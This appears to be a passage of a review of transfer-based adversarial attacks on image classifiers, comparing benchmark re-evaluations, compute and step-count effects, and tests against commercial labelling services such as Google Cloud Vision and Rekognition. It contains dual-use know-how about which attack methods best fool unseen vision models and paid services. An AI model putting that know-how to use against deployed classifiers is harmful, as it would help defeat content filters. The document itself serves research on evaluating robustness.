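The result for VT is unsurprising because its formula reduces to averaging gradients over noisy copies. However, TA-Bench's noise augmentation baseline stays within the perturbation budget, whereas the Zhao evaluation lists VT's usual range as 1.5 times the budget. Part of the baseline's advantage may therefore come from milder noise. Running both with the same noise range would show whether it does.

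The result is more damaging for IR and TAIG, whose formulas don't reduce as neatly to plain averaging, but it doesn't refute the theory behind them. Perturbations whose parts interact less might well transfer better, as the IR paper argues. Randomly removing patches could simply reduce those interactions more effectively than an explicit penalty does.

RAP would need a similar control, such as an attack that averages nine randomly altered copies per step. Qin and colleagues compare RAP with EOT, which optimizes an image over random transformations. If EOT gets as many gradients as RAP, that comparison can separate the benefit of searching for the worst nearby point from that of sampling nearby points at random.

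In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues cut SI and Admix to a single copy, chosen at random from the usual set at each step, instead of giving competing attacks more copies. This takes little compute, which makes it easier to test many combinations of augmentations, but one random copy gives a noisy gradient, which may hurt some augmentations more than others. The Zhao evaluation's five copies reduce that noise but take five times as much compute. If two augmentations ranked differently with one copy than with five, neither result alone would be enough to show which is better.

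### Momentum attacks and the stopping point

The number of steps can favour an attack even when every attack uses one gradient per step. Zhao and colleagues found that the momentum attacks MI, NI and PI (here a variant of NI, unrelated to the patch-wise PI-FGSM in TransferAttack) converged within 10 steps, while attacks from the other iterative families needed more. Running the momentum attacks longer could lower their success on the victims. This decline also appeared with three other surrogates, and on ViT and a model defended specifically against transfer attacks.

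A benchmark that runs every attack for 10 steps measures momentum attacks near their peak but ends many others before they converge. Running every attack for 100 steps gives slower attacks time to converge but takes momentum attacks well past their peak. TransferAttack, which uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks, and TA-Bench, which uses 100, could disagree partly for this reason.

The number of steps can even change which of two attacks in the same family performs better. NI and PI both compute the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image. NI finds that point by following all the accumulated gradients, while PI follows only the latest one. NI is better in the first few steps, but PI then overtakes it.

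In the Zhao evaluation's main results, momentum attacks run for 10 steps and the other iterative attacks for 50. These step counts suit how quickly each attack converges, but MI then uses 10 gradients per image, the PGD baseline 50, and DI 250. Compute is equal in comparisons within the input-augmentation family but not in comparisons with PGD.

Attacks with inner loops or delayed stages are especially sensitive to the number of steps. Qin and colleagues found that RAP performs slightly worse than its baseline at first and overtakes it only after more steps. The late-start version begins its inner search at step 100, so it would be identical to its baseline in a 10-step benchmark.

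### Plotting transfer against cost

One remedy is to publish a curve of transfer against the number of steps, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the attack hasn't converged. If it has started to fall, the attack has begun to overfit the surrogate. When attacks use different numbers of gradient evaluations per step, the horizontal axis should show gradient evaluations instead. On a plot by steps, RAP might overtake its baseline at step 50, but by then it would have used 450 gradients, enough to run the baseline for 450 steps.

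If the step size is fixed, the experimenter can draw the whole curve from one run of the attack by saving the image after, say, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and testing each saved version. In some set-ups, though, the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so each point on the curve needs its own run. With a budget of 16/255, for example, a 10-step attack moves 1.6 levels at a time and a 100-step attack moves 0.16. The resulting curve also measures something different, because the step size changes along with the number of steps.

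The curve has to show success on victim models because the surrogate's loss is a poor substitute. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) tested AdaMI-FGM, which is better suited than MI-FGSM to maximizing the surrogate's loss, and found its transfer success unsatisfactory compared with MI-FGSM's. The paper concludes that solving the surrogate problem more accurately doesn't necessarily improve transfer. A researcher who stops when the loss levels off may stop too late.

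Choosing the best point on the curve is a form of tuning, so researchers shouldn't do it on the same victim models they use to report results. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) varied the number of steps for a targeted attack on six commercial multimodal models, with 100 image pairs per model. The average success rate was 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500, and the paper uses 300 as its default. The gain from 100 to 300 is large enough to trust, but the small differences after that could partly reflect which image pairs were used. An attacker with no access to the six models also couldn't have chosen the number of steps this way.

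*LGV* more cautiously sets the number of steps at 50, because attacks on the ordinary surrogate, its baseline, perform best at around that number. If the new method still does better, its advantage can't be attributed to running the baseline for too few or too many steps.

### Targeted attacks judged too early

Early stopping has distorted results most clearly for targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that researchers had typically kept the limit of 20 steps or fewer used for untargeted attacks, and had concluded that simple targeted methods hardly transfer. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that targeted attacks need about 300 steps to converge, compared with about 10 for untargeted attacks.

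Zhao, Liu and Larson (the first author also led the Zhao evaluation) compared three losses, each combined with DI, TI and momentum. One was cross-entropy. Another, Po+Trip, increases the size of the gradient as the attack proceeds and adds a term that pushes the image away from its original class. The logit loss only raises the target class's logit. The table shows targeted success when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and the average over six victims when the attacker uses several surrogates with architectures similar to the victim's.

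| Loss | One surrogate, 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Several surrogates, 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% | 57.8% | 88.1% |

With one surrogate, the three losses are within 2.6 points of each other at 20 steps and 30 points apart at 300. With several, Po+Trip beats cross-entropy by 5.2 points at 20 steps and trails it by 3.3 at 100. A paper that stopped at 20 steps would report Po+Trip as an improvement. (At 100 steps, all three attacks are close to saturation in the second test, so it says little about which loss is best.)

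Zhao, Liu and Larson explain the difference by the gradient of each loss with respect to the target class's logit $z_t$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target class. When $p_t$ reaches 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to 0.01, while the logit gradient is unchanged. They argue that cross-entropy therefore stops making progress.

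This can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks use only the sign of the gradient. Dividing every entry by 100 doesn't change the signs or the next step, unless the numbers become too small to represent, and MI-FGSM's normalization removes the gradient's overall size anyway. The gradient's direction also matters, since cross-entropy pushes the logits of competing classes down as well as pushing the target's up, while the logit loss uses only the target's. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) explains the problem more directly. With cross-entropy, the logits of the target and the other classes all rise quickly in the first few steps, and the margin between them soon stops growing. An image with a small margin on the surrogate is less likely to cross another model's decision boundary, however many steps the attack takes.

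Longer runs also changed how simple attacks compare with resource-intensive ones. TTP trains a separate generator for each target class, using extra data. It succeeds on 79.6% of images when transferring from a single ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 75.9% for the logit attack. With four ResNets as sources, the logit attack succeeds on 99.4% and TTP on 92.9%. The earlier belief that targeted transfer required trained generators came partly from tests in which the simpler attacks were stopped too soon.

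### When unequal cost is acceptable

A real attacker may not care how many gradients an attack uses. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps is unrealistic. Their 300-step attacks took about three seconds per image on a Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2016. If time scales with the number of gradients, using 20 copies would take about a minute. Someone trying to get a single picture past a filter would wait that long for a slightly better chance of success.

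Comparing attacks that use unequal compute is therefore acceptable when the claim concerns the threat to a victim, as long as the paper states how much each attack uses. But if compute barely matters to the attacker, they would run DI with 20 copies too, so VT's 68.62% should be compared with DI's 76.46%. Such comparisons should test every attack at its best setting, rather than keep the older one at a single copy.

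Running time matters more to someone who needs many images. At a minute each, 1,000 images take about 17 hours on one such processor, and a benchmark of 100 such attacks would take more than two months. A developer who wants to test each new version of a model might reasonably choose an attack that is two points weaker and 20 times faster.

### Settings to fix and costs to report

To show that a new idea works, a comparison should use the same surrogate, images, perturbation budget and number of gradient evaluations per image for every attack. Attacks can divide those gradients differently between steps and copies. With 200 gradients, DI could take 200 steps with one copy each, 40 steps with five or 10 steps with 20, and the best division may differ between attacks. Researchers should choose the division and the stopping point for each attack on separate images and models. If the new method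 includes random augmentation or averaging, the baselines should include a plain attack with the same augmentation and number of gradients. Li and colleagues also recommend a stronger optimization back-end, since some gains disappear when the baseline improves.

The paper should then report:

- steps, step size, input copies and inner-loop steps for each attack
- total gradient evaluations per image, with the number of surrogates
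- any training of a generator or surrogate, as a separate one-off cost
- running time and hardware, because a gradient through a large transformer takes longer than one through ResNet-50
- transfer at several gradient counts, including the baseline's best.

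## What large re-evaluations found

Nearly every attack paper reports that its method beats earlier ones, but many of these gains shrink, and some become losses, when other researchers rerun the attacks under the same conditions. The clearest cause is the optimization back-end, the basic iterative procedure to which an attack adds its new component.

### TA-Bench with a weak and a strong back-end

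Papers that propose a new loss or a new way to train the surrogate often test it on top of plain I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Li and colleagues suspected that a better basic procedure might give the same benefit, so before comparing such methods in TA-Bench, they searched for the best combination of existing augmentations and momentum rules. The best combination adds uniform noise to the image, removes random patches of the perturbation, applies DI's resizing and TI's shifts, and updates the image with PI's version of momentum.

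At 8/255, this back-end leaves victims at 42.42% accuracy, averaged over all ten surrogates, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM (lower accuracy means a stronger attack). Both procedures use 100 gradients per image, because the back-end makes only one altered copy of the image per step. Anyone who had combined these published tricks would have lowered accuracy by 49 points without computing more gradients. No part lowers accuracy much on its own. I-FGSM leaves it at 89.32% with added noise and at 87.64% with PI momentum.

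The choice of momentum rule hardly matters. In the full combination, after 100 steps, MI gives 42.46%, and its refinements NI and PI give 42.45% and 42.42%.

Li and colleagues then added each method to both back-ends. The table shows by how many points each method lowered the victims' average accuracy, compared with the same back-end alone. A negative number means the method weakened the attack.

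| Method | Surrogate | Added to I-FGSM | Added to the strong back-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAA | All ten | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| ILA++ | All ten | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| FIA | All ten | 11.5 | −11.7 |
| TAP | All ten | 0.3 | −9.1 |
| RFA | ResNet-50 | 40.3 | −7.3 |
| DRA | ResNet-50 | 39.2 | −15.4 |
| MoreBayesian | ResNet-50 | 24.4 | 8.6 |
| LGV | ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| SGM | Swin-B | 4.3 | 21.0 |
| SE | DeiT-B | 1.1 | 18.0 |
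| PNA | DeiT-B | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| LinBP | ConvNeXt-B | −0.7 | 14.8 |

With I-FGSM, NAA is the best of the methods that change the loss or the gradient computation. On the strong back-end it makes almost no difference on average (42.60% accuracy against 42.42% without it), though it helps on some surrogates, such as MLP-Mixer, and hurts on others, such as ResNet-50. Other methods pushed accuracy far lower on this back-end, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that NAA and the augmentations both stop the perturbation from overfitting the surrogate, so an attacker using one gains little by adding the other.

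RFA and DRA are the two best methods in the table with the I-FGSM back-end, but with the strong back-end both do worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. DRA also does slightly worse with the strong back-end than with I-FGSM (51.10% against 48.55%). These results depend on the budget, and DRA's ranking is one of the main points on which benchmarks disagree.

In the bottom four rows, the weak back-end obscures a real gain. A researcher who tested SE only with I-FGSM would have seen a one-point improvement and might have dropped the idea. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, since an attack has more room to move accuracy from 37% than from 90%, but that can't explain all of it. SE lowers the ratio of right to wrong answers from 9.3 to 8.2 with I-FGSM, and from 0.58 to 0.23 with the strong back-end.

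Those four rows show favourable surrogates, though. On others, the same methods can weaken the strong back-end. SE raises victims' accuracy from 32.74% to 35.93% on ViT-B, and LinBP raises it from 52.98% to 90.10% on EfficientNetV2-M. SGM, which dates from 2020, is the most dependable of the four. On the 15 victims that Li and colleagues kept out of tuning, it improved the strong back-end for all eight surrogates on which it can run, lowering average accuracy from 50.0% to 41.8%.

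The pattern mostly holds under the L2 budget. NAA again comes first with I-FGSM, and MoreBayesian leads the retrained surrogates on the strong back-end. But ILA++ goes from a small gain to a clear loss there (60.64% against 55.46%), and SE is worse than plain I-FGSM.

A new method needs a compute-matched control as well as a strong back-end. VT, IR and TAIG performed worse than plain augmentation with the same number of gradients, as described under matched compute.

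### Rankings in the TransferAttack benchmark

The 2026 TransferAttack benchmark covers far more attacks, but with one weak back-end, MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues used it for every category except gradient-based and generator attacks, unless an attack replaced the update rule. Their averages cover 13 models, including the surrogate.

VMI-FGSM, published in 2021, averages 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that follow it in the benchmark's chronological list, 10 score lower, 4 score higher by two points or less, and 7 score higher by about 10 to 25 points. The results for input transformations are similar. DEM, an early multi-copy attack, scores 68.1%, and of the 15 that follow it, 7 score lower and 1 ties.

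Unequal compute explains some of the low scores, such as AdaMSI-FGM's, and also affects the top ones. Wang and colleagues describe at least five of the seven attacks that clearly beat VMI-FGSM as combining gradients from several points at each step. But extra gradients don't guarantee a good score. MIG, which combines gradients along a path of altered images, averages 47.9%, and DTA, which takes several small look-ahead steps, averages 41.2%.

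The next table compares the highest-scoring attacks with two older ones. The fourth column averages results over the seven undefended victim models, excluding the surrogate. Wang and colleagues did not publish gradient counts for these attacks, so the last column is inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack | What it changes | Published average | Seven undefended victims | Gradients per step |
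|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Update rule | 38.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
| VMI-FGSM | Update rule | 52.7% | 54.6% | 20 or 21 |
| MEF | Update rule | 77.5% | 86.7% | Several |
| DRA | Surrogate | 86.4% | 88.2% | 1, after fine-tuning the surrogate |
| OPS | Input | 91.2% | 96.5% | Several |

MEF looks for an image whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, so it computes gradients at neighbouring points, reusing some of them to save work. It is unclear how much of its 25-point lead over VMI-FGSM would remain at equal compute. OPS accumulates gradients over many transformed versions of the image, so ten steps of OPS take much more computation than ten steps of MI-FGSM. DRA probably takes the least computation of the three for someone who needs many images, because it needs fine-tuning only once. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses, but they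 should have done so in their own tables.

OPS's first place probably isn't specific to this benchmark. OPS also ranked first among the seven attacks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, at both 16/255 and 4/255, and was the restricted attacker's best choice in Fenaux and colleagues' game. These results don't show whether OPS does well because its method is better or because it uses more gradients. Giving DI as many gradients as OPS would be a good test.

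In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues ranked SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, first among untargeted transfer attacks. In the TransferAttack benchmark, SIA averages 71.1%, behind five other input transformations. All five come after SIA in the chronological list, and BlackboxBench covers attacks only up to 2023. SIA beats every transformation listed before it, so the two rankings agree more than SIA's positions suggest.

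Both benchmarks mostly use ordinary victim models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that conclusions from earlier benchmarks do not hold for more robust models.

### Targeted attacks and summaries that don't match the tables

Some of Wang and colleagues' conclusions conflict with their own numbers enough to mislead someone who reads only the takeaways.

In one large re-evaluation, the researchers write that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform those designed for untargeted ones, but the four targeted designs average 20.7% and the five untargeted designs 31.9%. They also credit Everywhere Attack, a targeted design, with the best results on nearly all models. But it averages 41.3%, while L2T, an untargeted design that learns which transformations to combine at each step, averages 56.6% and beats it on every undefended victim.

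Only some attacks on a surrogate's intermediate features beat attacks on its final class scores. CFM, which mixes in features from clean images, beats them easily. But FFT, which also works on intermediate features, averages 13.3%, slightly below the simple logit attack at 14.8%. Excluding the surrogate from the average widens the gap to 6.3% against 11.2%. Po+Trip, which Wang and colleagues also count as a feature method, drops to 4.3%. This supports Zhao, Liu and Larson's finding that a plain logit loss beats Po+Trip when both run long enough.

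Including surrogates in the average success rate inflates it most when there are several of them. A plain targeted attack on four CNNs at once has a published average of 26.2%, but nearly all of that comes from the four CNNs, which the attacker already holds. The average on the nine other models is 0.3%.

### Combining several surrogates

An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once to craft adversarial examples. The basic version weights the surrogates equally. Later methods adjust the weights, reduce conflicts between the surrogates' gradients, or search for weaknesses the surrogates share.

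CWA, introduced in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), is an example of the last kind. The paper concluded that finding common weaknesses improves transfer, but CWA does much worse than plain averaging in the TransferAttack benchmark. The last two columns of the table below are averages over the four CNN surrogates and over four vision transformers that the attacker did not use.

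| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Four surrogates | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 66.8% | 99.7% | 54.4% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 99.6% | 54.1% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 99.6% | 54.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 96.0% | 55.3% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 96.8% | 39.7% |
| MBA | 74.1% | 98.9% | 71.0% |

AdaEA averages 0.3 points higher than the plain ensemble, and SVRE, CWA and SMER average lower, although Wang and colleagues conclude that all four outperform plain ensembles. With 1,000 images, the differences between the first four rows are too small to interpret without a paired test.

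SMER's results are another reason to leave the surrogates out of the average. Most of its 1.5-point deficit comes from those models, which the attacker already has, and it is slightly ahead on the transformers.

CWA may have done poorly because it needs more than ten steps to converge. Its images fool ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the plain ensemble. If ten steps are too few, the benchmark shows that CWA is slow, but not whether it transfers worse once it has converged. Running both attacks for more steps would show whether it does.

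MBA, which TA-Bench calls MoreBayesian, is the strongest method overall. It samples variants of its surrogate from an estimated distribution over the parameters. TA-Bench ranks it first among retrained surrogates on the strong back-end, and BlackboxBench ranks it first for targeted transfer. In Wang and colleagues' targeted test, it succeeds on 24.5% of images on the nine models outside the ensemble, one percentage point behind the leader, SASD-WS. Few methods do well on three benchmarks with different budgets and victims, so this is among the more reliable results in the field.

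### TransferBench and the value of queries

Some ensemble attacks also send a few queries to the victim. Brau and colleagues divide these attacks into two alternating parts. For an untargeted attack on $m$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_m$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the attacker first computes

$$x'(w) = \arg\max_{\|z-x\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, \mathcal{L}(f_j(z), y)$$

using only the surrogates. The attacker then submits $x'(w)$ to the victim and uses the answer to choose new weights. If the victim resembles the third surrogate, for example, $w_3$ should grow.

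Cai (2022) describes BASES, which starts from equal weights and searches for better ones. BASES reportedly needed about 3 queries per image on average to exceed 90% targeted success, at least 30 times fewer than the best earlier methods.

Brau and colleagues re-tested BASES and seven similar methods: SubSpace, SimbaODS, Hybrid, GFCS, GAA, DSA and DSWEA. In the original papers, six of the eight used three or four surrogates, DSWEA used ten, and BASES used twenty. A pool of twenty is more likely to contain a model close to the victim, so those results are weak evidence of which search method is best.

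TransferBench has three kinds of scenario:

- In the homogeneous scenario, the surrogates come from the victim's own family of architectures.
- In the heterogeneous scenario, they come from other families.
- The robust scenario pairs homogeneous surrogates with victims trained to resist attacks.

It runs them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Brau and colleagues give the number of settings as 17 in the published paper and its abstract, but as 16 in the project website's description and 6 in its summary. Three kinds of scenario on two datasets would account for the 6. The larger numbers are presumably counts of particular combinations of surrogates and victims.

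The baselines matter more than the count. One is the naive average, which keeps the weights equal instead of adjusting them to the victim. Others are transfer attacks that use no queries. In another control, the attacker queries the victim only to check whether an image fools it and doesn't change the weights.

That control is necessary because an attacker who may query is also an attacker with several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $q$ attempts works is

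$$1 - (1-p)^q$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.4$, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 92%, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Real attempts on one photograph are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, comparing five attempts by a clever method with one attempt by a simple method attributes the benefit of retrying to the clever method.

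Brau and colleagues report that refining the weights never improved on the naive average, and that checking for success without updating the weights did better than the refinement strategies. In their abstract, they say more mildly that refinement brings little to no benefit. Similar surrogates transferred well, but surrogates from other families sharply reduced success. They conclude that surrogate similarity, not algorithm design, produced most of the reported gains.

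TransferBench undermines the claim that the search over weights explains Cai's figure of 3 queries, but not the figure itself. An attack that usually works on its first or second submission will have a low query count whether or not the search contributes anything.

The results in BlackboxBench seem to conflict with those of Brau and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks with surrogates, including BASES, need fewer queries and smaller perturbations than other query attacks, many of which use no surrogate. Brau and colleagues compared them with transfer attacks that don't use the victim model's outputs. Both results make sense if these attacks owe most of their success to the surrogates, since a query attack would then gain a lot from adding surrogates, while a transfer attack, which already has them, would gain very little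 from adding queries.

*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024), which introduced SMER, also supports the finding about similar surrogates. It reports that existing ensemble attacks transfer well from CNNs to other CNNs but succeed much less often when the victims are vision transformers or the ensemble mixes CNNs and transformers.

### Why DRA wins in one benchmark and loses in another

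DRA trails an ordinary ResNet-50 by 15 points in TA-Bench but leads its category in the TransferAttack benchmark with 86.4%, 12 points ahead of the next attack made on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The perturbation budget and the back-end together explain most of this contradiction, and Li and colleagues' appendix gives the supporting numbers. The table gives the victim models' average accuracy under attacks made on ResNet-50.

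| Surrogate | I-FGSM, 8/255 | Strong back-end, 8/255 | I-FGSM, 16/255 | Strong back-end, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.79% | 35.70% | 76.99% | 15.30% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 52.81% | 10.93% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 15.18% | 9.67% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 13.43% | 14.66% |

Wang and colleagues' setting, MI-FGSM at 16/255, is closest to the third column of numbers. DRA is the best surrogate there too. Its 13.43% accuracy means a success rate of 86.6%, close to the 88.2% it reaches on Wang and colleagues' undefended victims. The victims and the number of steps differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the two benchmarks are consistent on how DRA behaves at 16/255 with a simple back-end.

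The re-evaluations disagree about what to compare DRA with. Its advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 at a perturbation limit of 16/255 falls from 63.6 points to 0.6 once the ordinary model has the strong back-end. In the TransferAttack tables, L2T, an attack from a different category, succeeds with an ordinary ResNet-50 on 85.5% of images on the seven undefended victims, only 2.7 points less than DRA. But DRA keeps a large lead over L2T on the defended models.

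The reason DRA needs the larger budget is less certain. Zheng and colleagues grouped it with FIA, NAA and IAA as attacks that aim for semantically meaningful changes, and found that such attacks generally need higher budgets to stay strong. This is plausible, since changing what a picture appears to show should require changing pixels by more than a few levels.

### Admix, SI and TI

Admix ranked last in its family of attacks in the Zhao evaluation but beat DI in the TransferAttack benchmark, most likely because it uses more gradients per step there. Momentum could also contribute, since TransferAttack runs both attacks with it, while the Zhao evaluation runs DI without it.

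TA-Bench reports a third result, that adding Admix to the strong back-end, with one copy each, weakens the attack and raises the victim models' accuracy from 42.42% to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling or mixing the image while also removing patches of the perturbation changes the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's usual input. They used default settings throughout, so milder settings might combine better.

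Even that verdict depends on the surrogate. SI, which is part of Admix, also makes the strong back-end slightly worse on average, at about 43%, but it has large and opposite effects on two of the surrogates. Adding SI weakens the attack with ResNet-50, raising victims' accuracy from 35.70% to 42.92%, and strengthens it with EfficientNetV2-M, lowering their accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00%. A paper that used only one of these models could therefore find SI either harmful or clearly helpful, depending on the model.

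TI's results also conflict, probably because the poor one came from a weaker implementation. TI ranked second on two of four victims in the Zhao evaluation, but in the TransferAttack benchmark, adding it to MI-FGSM lowers success on undefended victims from 34.3% to 31.1%. Wang and colleagues blur the gradient, an approximation that takes less compute. Li and colleagues shifted the image itself because they found that more effective, and the Zhao evaluation's use of five copies suggests that it did the same.

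### NAA and the number of steps

The benchmarks also differ sharply on NAA, even at the same budget. With a ResNet-50 surrogate at 16/255, adding NAA to I-FGSM lowers victims' accuracy in TA-Bench from 76.99% to 30.41%, which raises the success rate by 46.6 points. In the TransferAttack benchmark, NAA has a 40.4% success rate against undefended victims, only 6 points higher than MI-FGSM alone.

Momentum explains a little of this, because MI-FGSM is a stronger starting point than I-FGSM. The number of steps probably explains more. NAA had 100 steps in TA-Bench but 10 in the TransferAttack benchmark. Ten were probably too few, since NAA fooled its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, compared with 99.9% for MI-FGSM.

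The two studies also differ in tuning. Li and colleagues chose NAA's settings separately for each surrogate, using 500 validation images. This could matter a great deal because feature-based attacks are sensitive to the choice of layer. Running Wang and colleagues' version for 100 steps, first with its current settings and then with Li and colleagues' settings, would separate the effect of step count from the effect of tuning.

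### Claims and outcomes

Accuracy figures in this table come from TA-Bench, where lower is stronger. Other percentages are success rates.

| Published claim | Re-test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NAA's feature loss improves transfer | TA-Bench, strong back-end, 8/255 | Gain vanished: 42.60% accuracy against 42.42% without it |
| FIA's feature loss improves transfer | TA-Bench, strong back-end, 8/255 | Reversed: 54.14% against 42.42% |
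| RFA's adversarially trained surrogate transfers better | TA-Bench, strong back-end | Reversed at 8/255; survived at 16/255 |
| DRA's fine-tuned surrogate transfers better | TA-Bench, strong back-end; TransferAttack, MI-FGSM | Reversed at 8/255; level with the baseline at 16/255; large gain over MI-FGSM |
| SGM's use of skip connections improves transfer | TA-Bench, strong back-end, 15 new victims | Survived on all eight surrogates |
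| SE and PNA improve attacks made on transformers | TA-Bench, strong back-end, 8/255 | Large gains on DeiT-B; SE hurt on ViT-B |
| Bayesian surrogates transfer better | TA-Bench, TransferAttack, BlackboxBench | Survived in all three |
| Newer gradient attacks improve on earlier ones | TransferAttack, 21 attacks against VMI-FGSM | 10 lower, 4 about level, 7 clearly higher; compute not matched |
| OPS improves transfer | TransferAttack | Survived, with the highest average; compute not matched |
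| CWA beats a plain ensemble | TransferAttack, 10 steps | Reversed: 59.7% against 66.8%; possibly too few steps |
| AdaEA, SVRE and SMER beat a plain ensemble | TransferAttack | No clear gain |
| Queries help an attacker choose ensemble weights | TransferBench | Little or no benefit over equal weights |
| Admix improves on DI | Zhao evaluation, TransferAttack | Lost with equal copies; won with more gradients per step |

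## Tests against commercial image-labelling services

In most benchmarks, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same ImageNet photographs, with the same 1,000 classes. Tests against commercial image-labelling services lack this overlap. A customer uploads a picture to a service such as Google Cloud Vision or Amazon's Rekognition, pays a fee and gets back a list of labels with confidence scores. An attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training data, or how the service resizes and compresses uploads.

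Deciding whether an attack succeeded is difficult. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that outsiders have no full list of Google's labels, the number of labels returned varies by image, and the scores seem to be neither probabilities nor logits. The most specific label may also appear below broader ones. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of a baseball for which Rekognition returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but an evaluator who checked only the top one for "baseball" would count an error.

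Fees keep the tests small, and a provider can change its model without notice. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that Rekognition continues to learn from new data. If a researcher tests one attack in March and another in June, the model may have changed in between. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) gives the exact date of its tests, 7 April 2017, so readers know how old the results are. A researcher comparing several attacks could also submit all the images in random order and send some unmodified photographs at both the start and the end. If the service's answers to those photographs differ, its model has probably changed.

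### Early tests on hosted models

Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. According to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, they controlled the training and test data, small pictures of handwritten digits and traffic signs. They queried each hosted model for labels and trained their surrogate on the answers. The correct labels came from their own datasets, so they could count errors as in a laboratory test.

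*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* attacked Clarifai, a commercial image classification service, without knowledge of its model, training data or label set and without querying it to build a surrogate. The paper's laboratory tests measured untargeted transfer by the victim model's accuracy and targeted transfer by the "matching rate", the share of adversarial images that receive the target label. Both were calculated on 100 photographs that all five of the paper's models classified correctly. Clarifai's labels are very different from ImageNet's, so neither measure can be used there until someone decides which Clarifai labels correspond to each class. Both untargeted and targeted images transferred to Clarifai. This was the first documented success of this kind against a service whose training data the attackers did not know.

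### The Mao study

Mao and colleagues ran the first large systematic test, on Google Cloud Vision, Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud (Aliyun) and Baidu Cloud. For object classification, they used 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. They also tested gender classification with 200 photographs of faces on every service except Google's, which didn't offer it.

The main surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. Each depth was trained with and without ImageNet pretraining, and on ordinary, augmented or adversarial data, which makes 18 surrogates. Combining these with nine attacks gives 162 settings. Another 18 settings, apparently from one Inception-v3 and one VGG-16 surrogate, bring the total to 180. Each setting produced 200 images, for a total of 36,000 per task.

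The nine attacks include FGSM, FGSM with a random start, PGD, and single-step and iterative attacks that push an image towards the surrogate's least likely class. UAP adds one perturbation to every photograph. DeepFool, CW and BLB look for the smallest change that works. The perturbation limit was 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

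To match labels, they read each service's answers to the unmodified photographs of a class $c$ and picked out the relevant ones by hand. These form the set $M_c$. They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold $\sigma$, which they set at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, because the latter two give many of their labels low scores. If $P$ is the list of labels $l$ and scores $s$ that a service returns, then

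$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{some } (l,s) \in P \text{ has } s > \sigma \text{ and } l \in M_c$$

The misclassification rate is the share of submitted images whose true class doesn't match the labels the service returns. The matching rate is the share for which the surrogate's wrong class matches those labels. An image can count towards both rates, but if the service lists the true class and the wrong one together, the image counts only towards the matching rate.

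The hand-picked label sets can bias both rates. If $M_c$ omits an acceptable label, the misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. Including a label that is too broad, such as "sports" for a baseball, has the opposite effect. Mao and colleagues took the labels only from answers to unmodified photographs, so if a service called a beagle "hound" only after the attack, that reasonable answer would count as an error. They think they missed very few acceptable labels.

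The table gives averages over the 162 ResNet settings.

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the services, because the services' thresholds and label sets differ. The misclassification rates are calculated over every image submitted, so they include photographs that a service already got wrong. In the gender test, which needs no label matching, average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 8.2% on female faces and from 3.6% to 11.7% on male faces.

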